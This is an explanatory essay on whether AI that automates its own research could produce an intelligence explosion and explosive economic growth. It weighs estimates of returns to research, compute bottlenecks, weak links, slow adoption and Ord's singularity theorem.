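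GovAI extends the derivation to smarter AI. If developers learn to train models more efficiently, they can get a more capable model from the same chips. Chan and colleagues assume that doubling training efficiency has the same effect as doubling the number of researchers, which leaves the equation unchanged. They call this assumption questionable. It may understate the effect if numbers can't make up for ability, as in Kasparov's game against the crowd.

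*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reaches a less favourable conclusion about capability by treating it as the share of research tasks that AI can do. As long as people have to do some of the tasks, research capacity has a ceiling even with unlimited computing power:

ceiling = L / (1 − a)^(1/(1−σ))

*L* is the human research workforce, *a* is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ (sigma) measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is 0, every project needs all the tasks in fixed proportions, and automating 95% of them gives a limit of 20 times the human workforce, the same as when people only choose the questions. If σ is 0.5, the limit is 400 times.

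Greater capability raises this ceiling, but getting near it takes more AI labour. Efficiency gains increase the number of AI researchers, so the paper compares them to population growth. Without them, a fixed number of AI researchers would face ever harder problems, and progress would slow. Until AI can do everything, progress would also slow without gains in capability, because some tasks would still be left to people.

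### What proponents expect

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the argument to a wide audience in 2024 with his essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he calculated that by about 2027 the chips available for running AI might support the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, compared with a few hundred at a leading laboratory. He wrote that the AI researchers might soon work at ten or even a hundred times human speed.

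Aschenbrenner put algorithmic progress at about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, which compounds to a 100,000-fold gain over a decade. He argued that automated researchers could probably make that decade's gain in a year or less. This would be a jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, starting from AI already as good as an expert.

He made one cautious assumption, that a million times the research effort would make progress only ten times faster, mainly because researchers would be short of computing power for experiments. That corresponds to a λ of about 0.17 in the research production function, and growth would keep accelerating only if β were below that. His conclusion therefore relies less on the feedback loop than on the initial jump from hundreds of researchers to hundreds of millions, which he thought would outweigh diminishing returns for a good while.

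He also expected the last tenth or so of a researcher's job to be hard to automate, which he thought would add a couple of years. His best guess was a first version of an automated researcher in 2026 or 2027, the tenfold speed-up by 2028 and superintelligence by the end of the decade. According to GovAI, AI systems were completing 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision by August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier, and people were still closely involved in the rest.

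Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden tried to estimate the probabilities of different sizes of explosion in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They simulated it with a range of values for the initial speed-up, the returns ratio and the distance to physical limits. Their values for the returns ratio ran from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2.

Davidson and Houlden estimated a roughly 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, but only about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten years into the same period.

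These numbers aren't directly comparable with Aschenbrenner's decade, which counts only progress in algorithms. With hardware included, effective training compute has been growing about tenfold a year, so a 100,000-fold gain equals about five years of recent AI progress. That falls between Davidson and Houlden's two thresholds. Their estimates therefore imply a probability between 20% and 60% for the outcome that Aschenbrenner thought probable, and even conservative.

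### The slower loops through chips

AI could also improve itself through hardware. Davidson and colleagues distinguish the software loop from a chip technology loop, in which AI designs better chips, and a chip production loop, in which AI and robots build more chips. They call their numbers very rough.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for improvement |
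|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | research at AI companies | about three months to train a new model | 50% | a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | research at companies that design and make chips and chip-making machines | many months to produce the new chips in quantity | 65% | a millionfold |
| Chip production | building and running chip factories, including mining the materials | years to build a factory | 80% | 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

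They expect companies to automate software research first, because AI companies can observe their own work and generate the training data they need. Chip research relies more on knowledge that specialists pass on in person, and its experiments take place in the physical world. Automating chip production would require advanced robots, and robotics has progressed relatively slowly.

They think the slowest loop is the most likely to accelerate. If robots could build everything that robots and chip factories require, twice as many robots would build twice as much. Any improvement in the robots' design would then make growth faster than exponential, unless raw materials became much harder to extract. For chip technology, they rely on the historical record, in which each doubling of all research inputs produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. They expect a smaller return from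 doubling the thinking alone.

The loops would also reinforce one another, since better chips make new kinds of software worth trying even if the software loop has slowed down. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 75% with the software and chip technology loops together, and 90% with all three loops. These percentages leave out regulation, war and other human causes of delay.

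They describe three scenarios they find fairly plausible. In the rapid one, software improves at least a millionfold within months and helps shorten the delays in making chips. In the bumpy one, the software explosion slows down after about a thousandfold improvement, and AI progress has to wait for the hardware loops to speed up. In the gradual one, software and chip design aren't enough, so progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and becomes extremely fast only after robots begin to expand chip production.

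Economic growth could strengthen the loops, since a richer economy can pay for more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which discoveries in one field raise the productivity of research in others. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, the model reaches a singularity within six years when software research is fully automated but only 5% of the work in other sectors is. It does so even with bottlenecks, if automation spreads to the remaining tasks fast enough.

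## The case for slower change

Both arguments predict growth far outside the historical record. US growth has been stable at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, as the Stanford economist Charles Jones points out in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026). Americans adopted electricity, cars, antibiotics, computers and the internet in that time, and the long-run rate barely changed. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. But "you and I are not 100 million times more productive", Jones says in a remark quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026).

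At 2% a year, output grows about sevenfold in a century. It would have to grow about 22% a year to do that in ten years, or a little over 10% a year to do it in twenty. These rates are higher than the 13% and 6% for productivity alone, because output also grows when people build more machines and buildings.

Sceptics give different reasons for expecting slow change to continue. Many economists think growth is limited by the tasks machines can't yet do. Others stress how long people take to adopt new technology, or argue that research gets harder as fast as its tools improve. Some of these objections would rule out a century of progress in a decade, while others would only delay it.

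### Weak links

In 1986 the failure of a rubber seal, an O-ring, destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Better engines or computers would not have saved it. Jones uses the accident to illustrate what economists call a weak link, an essential input that limits the whole however good the other inputs are.

The simplest version has two inputs with equal weights:

Y = (½·X^ρ + ½·Z^ρ)^(1/ρ)

*Y* is output, *X* is the work that AI can do and *Z* is the work that only people can do. All three start at 1. The substitution parameter ρ (rho) measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of the other. The inputs are perfect substitutes when ρ is 1, and production needs both when ρ is below zero. If ρ is negative and *Z* stays fixed, X^ρ shrinks toward zero as *X* grows without limit, and output approaches a ceiling of 2^(−1/ρ).

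| ρ | Output when X grows tenfold | Output when X grows a thousandfold | Ceiling | Ceiling in years of growth at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | 35 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | about 5.7 | 88 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 32 | 175 |

Modest differences in ρ therefore determine whether the ceiling allows a century of growth. The ceiling also depends on *Z*. If everyone whose work AI took over moved to the remaining tasks, and this doubled *Z*, each ceiling would double. The middle one would rise to about 11, above the sevenfold growth of a normal century.

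The weights also matter. Software accounts for about 2% of US output, so if ρ is −1, an unlimited supply of free software would raise output by only about 2%. AI that could do most cognitive work would affect a far larger share of output.

A ceiling also limits how far output can rise, but not how fast. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) make this point about bottleneck arguments in general in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. If output rose to a ceiling of 5.7 times its starting level in ten years, growth would average about 19% a year and then stop.

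Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in a 2019 paper. They divided production into many tasks and let machines gradually take over more of them. When machines make some things very cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on them, and growth comes to depend on whatever is essential but hard to improve. Even so, their model allows explosive growth if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

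Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, tried to measure how much automation contributed to past growth. They found that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have improved at theirs. Automating a task brings little gain at first, because firms switch when the costs are about equal, but the gain grows as the machine improves. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if US businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to determine when firms automated each task, a step they call "heroic".

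They then simulated two futures. If AI continues the pattern of past automation across the private sector, growth rises only to 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060. In both cases, automation and ideas each produce more of the other, but growth explodes only once machines have taken over the last weak links.

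Critics of this case mostly object that it assumes automation will come too slowly. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario, but predicts at least 30%, arguing that automation will come sooner than Jones assumes. At 13% a year, an economy would fit a century of ordinary growth into about 16 years. Jones's model, one of the leading sceptical ones, can therefore produce roughly the compression claimed, starting around 2040.

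The results also depend heavily on the assumptions. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites much slower figures from a version of the same paper a few weeks older than the March one, with output 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion that might be detectable some time after 2100. Jones and Tonetti warn that their numbers are preliminary. Both of their scenarios base their speed on past automation, so neither assumes that AGI arrives at a particular date.

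In Jones's example of a remaining weak link, computers do the arithmetic quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. AGI as defined here would make those decisions too. The weak links left after AGI would mostly be physical work, which needs robots, and work that people reserve for themselves by law or preference. A shortage of robots would delay fast growth until factories had built enough of them. Permanently reserving an essential task for people could prevent fast growth, if the resulting limit was low enough. Jones adds that the dangers may not be delayed even if the benefits are, because damage to one link can harm the whole chain.

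### Slow adoption

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a different reason for slow change in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. Researchers may improve a method within months, but companies then have to learn what it can do reliably, and organisations have to change their procedures, training and rules before they benefit much. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take longest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

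Factories took decades to get much benefit from electricity. Owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big improvements came some forty years after the first power stations opened, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. In Britain and the United States, the electrification of factories and homes lasted from 1880 to 1950, according to Tom Davidson's 2021 report on explosive growth for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy.

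Davidson defines explosive growth as the world economy growing 30% a year, ten times the recent rate, and his definition includes the adoption of new technology. If change had been ten times as fast in the past, electrification would have taken seven years. The first commercial mobile phone went on sale in 1983 for about $10,000, and by 2021 around 3.5 billion people used smartphones. At the faster rate, that change would have taken about four years instead of 38.

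Davidson assumes AI that can do research, start businesses, and run and upgrade factories. New firms run by such AI could compete with old ones from the start, so change wouldn't depend on every existing firm reorganising first. The new firms would still need permits, buildings and willing customers.

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint article with forecasters who had written *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, but that strong AGI would not be if developers built and deployed it in the near future. The diffusion argument is therefore mainly a case for slow change before AGI, along with some doubt that AGI will come soon.

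Forecasts based on more limited AI are also weak evidence of what would happen after AGI. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and estimated 0.7 points a year. Over ten years, those rates would raise productivity by about 1% and 7%.

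Slow adoption would delay economic growth more than it would delay discovery. Researchers could find a cure years before most hospitals offered it. But engineers improve some technologies by watching people use them, so slow adoption would delay those improvements too.

### Research that resists acceleration

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself. But in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) argues that, on the best current data, the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away.

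A feedback loop of AI improving AI sustains itself if a 1% improvement leads to at least another 1% after one turn of the loop. If the feedback were only a tenth to a fifth as strong, a 10% improvement would lead to a further 1% to 2%, then to less than 0.5%, and the effect would die out. In a simple model, feedback that weak would add only about 11% to 25% to the progress that people, money and chips produced.

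*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Wu, 2026), a joint paper by nine economists, sets out a more detailed version. Two of the nine work at the AI evaluation organisation METR and took part because they wanted to know whether to expect AI capabilities to accelerate (METR, *Economics of recursive self-improvement*, 2026). In the paper's model, the strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities of its steps, where an elasticity is the percentage by which a step's output rises when its input rises by 1%. Three steps with elasticities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8 would make a loop with a strength of only 0.2, so moderate losses at each step can leave the whole loop weak.

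A rough calculation in the paper suggests that the feedback loops are currently too weak to sustain acceleration on their own, though they seem to be getting stronger. The economists also acknowledge that AI could improve on AI research benchmarks without improving at other valuable work. In that case, even a successful software loop might contribute little to medicine or energy.

The most striking evidence in Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026) is that each OpenAI researcher's use of tokens rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments each one ran rose only 1.6-fold. If that relationship held generally, doubling the tokens would bring about 7% more experiments. The exponent λ would then be about 0.1, well below the value of about 0.19 that MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative case requires.

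That would be a serious problem for both the argument from a surge in research effort and the software loop. But token counts are a poor measure of research effort, since a model can use more tokens by thinking longer about the same problem. Experiment counts don't measure quality, and the supply of chips limits how many experiments a company can run. People were also still directing much of the work, so the comparison describes an early stage of automation. The exponent could change a lot once AI can do the whole job.

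Naam also found that OpenAI's models needed human help on much shorter research tasks than coding benchmarks had suggested. He cites a report by Anthropic that more powerful AI has been key to maintaining the current pace of progress. On this view, AI is mostly making up for the growing difficulty of research. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) summarises *Are we approaching an intelligence explosion?*, by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. They find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it costs more than the last, and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

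More copies may not solve this. Naam argues that agents working in parallel can solve many problems faster, but that adding more of them helps much less with harder problems and may eventually stop helping. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert similarly predicts that adding computing power and agents will bring more waste and repetition. He borrows the idea of a "complexity brake" from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who thought that each advance in understanding intelligence would make the next one harder.

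Recent progress in mathematics is evidence for faster change. In 2026 OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and many people credit a large swarm of agents. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, argues that AI research resembles mathematics because models can check their answers and practise thousands of times, and he expects the same sudden change there. Whether that happens depends largely on how quickly and cheaply AI can check a research idea, since a proof needs only a proof checker but an idea for training models may need an expensive training run.

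Naam's argument also fits poorly with most estimates of the returns ratio for AI software, which are above 1. The ratio, however, assumes that AI does all the research, while Naam's figure describes today's loop, in which people still do part of it. He replies that diminishing returns would remain even if AI did everything, which is true, but the ratio already includes them. Data from partly automated laboratories can't show whether full automation would strengthen the loop five- to tenfold.

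In September, Naam saw no sign that AI progress was speeding up, though he said he could be wrong, noting that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. In November, METR reported an acceleration at Anthropic and guessed that AI was responsible for most of it.

If Naam is right even when research is fully automated, AI won't improve itself explosively. He still expects it to improve faster than nearly any other technology. Noah Smith writes in an introduction to Naam's essay that the AI of 2040 will look "godlike" with or without an explosion. So a large increase in AI research effort could still speed up the rest of science, unless extra effort yields as little as the OpenAI figures suggest.

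### Why steady growth might not last

Davidson replies that the steady record covers a short part of history. Ten thousand years ago, the world economy took around 3,000 years to double, and it now takes 20 to 30. Growth also seems to have slowed for about a thousand years after 1 CE before it picked up again. An economist who extrapolated from that millennium would have failed to predict the Industrial Revolution, so 120 years of steady growth can't rule out another acceleration.

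He also offers an explanation for why growth stopped accelerating. For most of history, new ideas such as better farming methods let the population grow, and a larger population produced more ideas. Around 1880, people in richer countries began to have fewer children even as their incomes rose, so new ideas made people richer without making them more numerous. Computers and electricity didn't restore this feedback, because they didn't create more researchers. AI that can replace researchers would restore it, since the wealth from new ideas would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas.

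Some evidence supports this account. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions long isolated from one another and found that the more people a region had in 10,000 BCE, the more advanced its technology was in 1500. But ancient growth figures are very uncertain. Many economists instead attribute the acceleration to a single change around the Industrial Revolution, such as a shift to production that depended less on land. Their theories give less reason to expect AI to speed growth up again.

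Erdil and Besiroglu show why the whole economy could accelerate even though ideas get harder to find. They write output as technology multiplied by capital:

Y = A·K^γ

*K* includes AI workers as well as machines, and γ (gamma) measures how much output rises when *K* does. If society reinvests part of its output in both research and capital, growth accelerates when

λ/β + γ > 1

The first term is the returns ratio, which is only about 0.3 for technology in general, so research alone would not sustain accelerating growth. But if a second factory with a second set of AI workers produces as much as the first, γ is 1 and the condition holds easily. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that it holds for any γ above about 0.68.

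They find that cheap AI workers could produce explosive growth even if technology stopped improving. They estimate that the computing power to match a human brain cost about $15,000 per worker at 2023 hardware prices. An economy that saved 20% of its output could then add AI workers and equipment fast enough to grow by more than 30% a year. If equipment wore out quickly, the economy would have to save about 40% to grow that fast, as some East Asian economies have done. The calculation assumes software as efficient as the brain and leaves out the cost of robots.

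Both results depend on AI being able to replace people in most or all jobs, which is the assumption at issue in the weak-links argument. Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections and judge that most are unlikely to be decisive. They find that many of the objections leave out how much growth a bottleneck would still allow. They also think that people who expect customers to refuse goods and services made by AI underrate how flexible highly capable AI would be.

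Overall, they estimate about even odds that widespread automation and explosive growth will both happen by 2100. Their probability of explosive growth *given* such automation must therefore be at least as high. They also warn that no one has tested the models under such conditions.

Davidson gave at least a 10% chance of explosive growth by 2100, based on a chance of more than 30% that human-level AI would arrive in time and a chance of more than a third that explosive growth would follow if it did. He also gave at least a 25% chance that growth would slow until the world economy took about 50 years to double. Many forecasters now expect human-level AI much sooner than they did then, so his estimate of the chance that explosive growth would follow it is more useful today than the 10%.

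Erdil and Besiroglu take regulation more seriously than any other objection, because governments could forbid the automation that fast growth requires. To prevent an acceleration altogether, governments would generally have to sustain worldwide coordination even as better chips and algorithms made powerful AI cheaper to train and more and more developers had reason to break the rules.

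## Do diminishing returns, scarce computing power or slow cycles stop the loop?

Governments would have less to restrain if the software loop couldn't keep accelerating by itself. The difficulty of finding improvements to AI software might grow faster than the AI workforce. AI researchers might run short of computing power for their experiments. Or each new generation of AI might take so long to build that the gains compound slowly.

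### Diminishing returns

The loop keeps speeding up only if the returns ratio, *r*, is above 1. Nobody can yet measure *r* for research that AI does alone, so researchers estimate it from past research done by people. If progress has been steady, *r* is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if efficiency doubles every year while research effort doubles every two years, *r* is 2.

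Many of the published estimates come from *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), in which Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho compared progress in five kinds of software with the research behind it. Ho and Whitfill added an estimate for language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). The newest estimate comes from Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026).

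| Software | Central estimate of *r* | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | *Estimating Idea Production* |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under constraints) | 1.1 | 0.25–3.1 | *Estimating Idea Production* |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | *Estimating Idea Production* |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | 0.46–3.7 | *Estimating Idea Production* |
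| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 | *Estimating Idea Production* |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* |

Only the chess estimate is below 1, but six of the eight ranges include values on both sides of it.

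Erdil and colleagues' best data came from the chess program Stockfish. More research effort clearly went with faster progress, but they couldn't tell how much effort caused progress and how much progress attracted effort. They also found that dividing the growth rate of one by that of the other gives too high a figure for chess, probably by a lot. Tadepalli's estimate for language models comes from that kind of division.

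In computer vision, the computing power needed for a given result halved about every nine months. Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by the number of researchers in the field, which treats them all as equally good and misses ideas borrowed from elsewhere. Eth and Davidson of Forethought also point out that the vision data describe the computing power needed to train a system, while how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can run depends on the computing power each one needs to run.

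Eth and Davidson also estimated *r* for algorithms in general. The median class of algorithm improved by 28% a year, while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7% a year, which would make *r* about 4. They warn against relying on this number, and nearly half of the algorithm classes in the data hardly improved. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation affects the economy, uses an *r* of 1.25, but one of the parameters behind that value is uncertain by roughly a factor of ten.

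Language models are the most relevant case, and the main difficulty is measuring how fast their efficiency improves. One version of the model in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that efficiency doubles every 8.8 months, with a 95% interval of 4.2 to 18.7 months. The number of staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of staff gives an *r* of 1.1, but the uncertainty about efficiency alone gives a range of 0.5 to 2.3.

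Tadepalli combined four estimates of efficiency growth, which range from 9% a year to more than threefold a year. The highest is based on the falling price of running open models at a fixed score on a science test, and the lowest on an experiment that retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations. The experiment accounted for a gain of about 6,900-fold between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes that help more as models get larger, and only a factor of 2.6 was independent of size. The size-independent gain alone would put *r* at about 0.1.

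Tadepalli's model also requires AI to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough. He used the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete to estimate a returns ratio of 3.45 for this automation, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. Both ratios were above 1 in 49% of his simulations. He warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because he chose the inputs to cover the published evidence. The rate of efficiency growth made the largest difference. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

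The best-known estimate depends as much on judgement as on data. Eth and Davidson started from figures like those for computer vision, then raised them by up to a factor of two for improvements made after training and up to another factor of two for new capabilities, which gave a best guess of 1 to 4. They lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 because past software progress happened while computing power was growing, and the software loop has to work without that growth.

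Software progress differs greatly between an *r* of 0.5 and an *r* of 2. If the first doubling of efficiency takes a month and *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and software improves about 13-fold in the first year. If *r* is 2, each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before, and efficiency in the mathematical model becomes infinite after about three and a half months.

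The same uncertainty affects Wu and colleagues' rough calculation that today's loop is too weak to sustain itself. They assumed that algorithms and research effort both triple each year, so *r* is 1. They measured capability with an index from Epoch AI, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Given their other estimates, the loop would sustain itself if each extra point raised research productivity by 15%. They estimated the actual increase at no more than about 9% per point, based on a fourfold gain that Anthropic engineers reported over a period in which the index rose 16 points.

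But they also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year. In that case *r* would be about 2.1 and the required gain would fall to around 7%, so 9% would be enough. Wu and colleagues think the engineers probably overstated their gain, so this doesn't show that the loop already sustains itself. But the conclusion depends heavily on one poorly measured growth rate.

### Scarce computing power

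AI researchers have to train models to find out whether their ideas work. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development, and final training runs used the rest. If the number of researchers rose a thousandfold while the stock of chips stayed fixed, each researcher would have a thousandth as much computing power for experiments.

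How much scarce computing power would slow progress depends on how well more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power, and a company responds by using 2% more computing power per researcher, σ is 2.

When σ is above 1, whether the loop continues still depends on how quickly returns diminish. When σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips caps research effort. Progress could then keep accelerating only if ideas got easier to find as they accumulated. If that were true, human researchers alone would have been enough for an explosion.

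Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from what AI companies bought as prices changed. They collected 27 observations, one per company per year, on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared computing power per employee with the ratio of wages to the price of computing.

They did this in two ways. The first treats any computing power as useful for research. The second assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest current models, so it counts how many such experiments a company could run.

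| Data and method | σ for raw computing power | σ for frontier-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

In theory σ can't be negative, but the main estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing, while at 2.58 computing power would hardly be a bottleneck.

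The results conflict because computing power got cheaper while frontier experiments got more expensive. If the price of computing falls to a tenth but the largest models need a hundred times as much of it, an experiment on that scale costs ten times as much. Companies spent a growing share of their money on computing over the period. If raw computing power matters most, they shifted spending towards something that was getting cheaper, which suggests that it can replace labour. But if frontier experiments matter most, the same spending suggests that companies couldn't manage without them, since their share of spending grew even as they became more expensive.

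The data can't show which description is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. This assumption determines the number of frontier-sized experiments and could make the second set of results badly wrong. Many of the wage figures came from job advertisements and salary websites, and the staff numbers include people who don't do research.

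There are also reasons to doubt the first set. If raw computing power were the right measure, allowing for the size of training runs shouldn't change the answer, but it does so completely. Whitfill and Wu describe their results as similar across all the checks, but calculating computing prices differently lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold.

A bottleneck could also leave room for a large speed-up. Tom Davidson argues this in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, using the same kind of formula as the weak-links argument. If σ is about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster, fitting ten years of progress at today's pace into four months. But the result depends heavily on σ. Models of AI and economic growth often use values between 0.5 and 0.67, based on how well machines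 replace workers across the economy. With equal weights on labour and computing power, those values would cap the speed-up at two to four times.

Computing power per researcher has already changed by orders of magnitude, which is one reason to expect a higher σ. If computing power and researchers were poor substitutes, a shortage of one or the other should have nearly stopped progress by now. This argument is weaker if research needs frontier-sized experiments, because the number of those per researcher has changed much less.

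Better software may also ease the bottleneck. If an algorithm halves the computing power needed to run an AI researcher and to run an experiment, the same chips can support twice as many of both. Research effort then doubles however poorly labour and experiments substitute for each other, and the loop again depends only on whether *r* is above 1. This works if researchers can keep learning from experiments on models of a given capability. It fails if every useful experiment has to be as large as the chips allow, because companies would use each gain in efficiency to train a more capable model on the same hardware instead of running more experiments.

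Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to find ways around a shortage of computing power. They could catch mistakes before running an experiment, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and work more on improvements that need little computing, such as better prompts and tools. They could also learn from smaller experiments. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

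Each company could run many more tests by keeping its experiments small, but Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed thousandfold advantage wouldn't change σ. The advantage would have to keep growing as AI improved. The retraining experiment is further evidence against relying on small tests. Most of the gains it measured were larger in larger models, so a researcher working only with small models might have missed their full value.

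Wu and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms help only when there is enough computing power to use them. In that case, with a fixed stock of chips, capabilities would eventually stop improving, however many good algorithms AI discovered. They also offer a less discouraging explanation for the retraining results. Companies were making their models larger, so they had little reason to look for algorithms that didn't suit large models.

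They suggest experiments that could produce better evidence. A company could randomly give some teams more researchers and others more computing power, then compare their progress. Running the experiment with AI researchers would cost less. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

### Growth that speeds up without becoming infinite

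The third obstacle is training time, which is often months for AI companies' most powerful models. Until a new model is ready, its predecessor has to do the research. Eth and Davidson reply that companies could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If efficiency rose 30-fold, for example, they could cut training time to a third and still have a tenfold gain left for a more powerful model. If each training run were shorter than the last, AI progress could become extremely fast.

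Ord examines how short the cycles would have to become. He begins with models that ignore cycles and treat improvement as continuous:

dA/dt = f(A)

*A* is a measure of AI capability, and *f* describes how fast AI improves at each level of capability. Growth is faster than exponential if f(A)/A keeps rising without limit. To find out whether growth is singular, Ord adds up the time that each small improvement takes:

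time to reach infinity = ∫ dA / f(A)

The integral runs from the starting level to infinity. If it is finite, *A* diverges at a definite date.

Suppose time is in years and *A* starts at 10. If f(A) = A², the total time is a tenth of a year, so *A* diverges after about five weeks. If f(A) = A·log(A), the total time is infinite, so *A* never diverges, but its growth is still doubly exponential. The proportional growth rate, log(A), rises forever, and *A* squares itself about every eight months, going from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million.

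The usual equations for the software loop can't produce this pattern. They make the rate of improvement a power of *A*, and under a power law, any growth faster than exponential is also singular. Ord therefore thinks some predictions of a singularity come from the choice of equation.

He suggests that growth could follow A·log(A), where *A* is the number of AI researchers, if each researcher becomes slightly more productive as the community grows, in proportion to the logarithm of its size. He admits that this is a narrow possibility, and that duplicated work or harder ideas could easily slow growth further. The possibility becomes much more important once the model includes cycles.

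### The singularity theorem

Real feedback loops work in steps. When a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the feedback gets louder in steps. Those steps are too short to matter much, but a step in AI development, from one system to the improved successor it helps to build, can last months or years. Ord calls the length of one step the generation time.

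If every step takes the same time, growth can't reach infinity by any given date, because there are only finitely many steps before then and each adds a finite amount. Growth can still be very fast. A system that starts at 1 and adds the square of its current value at each step goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3.2 million. If the same rule ran continuously, the system would reach infinity in the time the stepwise version takes to reach 2.

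For growth to be singular, the steps must therefore get shorter. Ord's singularity theorem gives two conditions, both of which are necessary:

- **The Zeno condition:** the generation times add up to a finite total, so infinitely many steps fit into a finite time.
- **The boundlessness condition:** the improvements add up to infinity, so capability eventually passes every level.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many steps can happen before any given date, so *A* is finite on that date. If the improvements have a finite total, *A* stays below some limit however many steps there are. But if the improvements add up to infinity and the generation times have a finite total, then for any level of capability, some step takes *A* past it, and all the steps end before a fixed date. *A* therefore passes every level before that date, so growth is singular.

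Ord's version of Solomonoff's idea satisfies both conditions. In it, AI does all the work needed to double computing speed, and the first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after it half a year, and so on. Infinitely many doublings therefore take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years in total.

Infinitely many steps may not fit into a finite time, even if the time each one takes shrinks towards zero. If the steps take 1 year, then ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on, their total has no limit. About 83 steps fit into the first five years and about 12,400 into the first ten.

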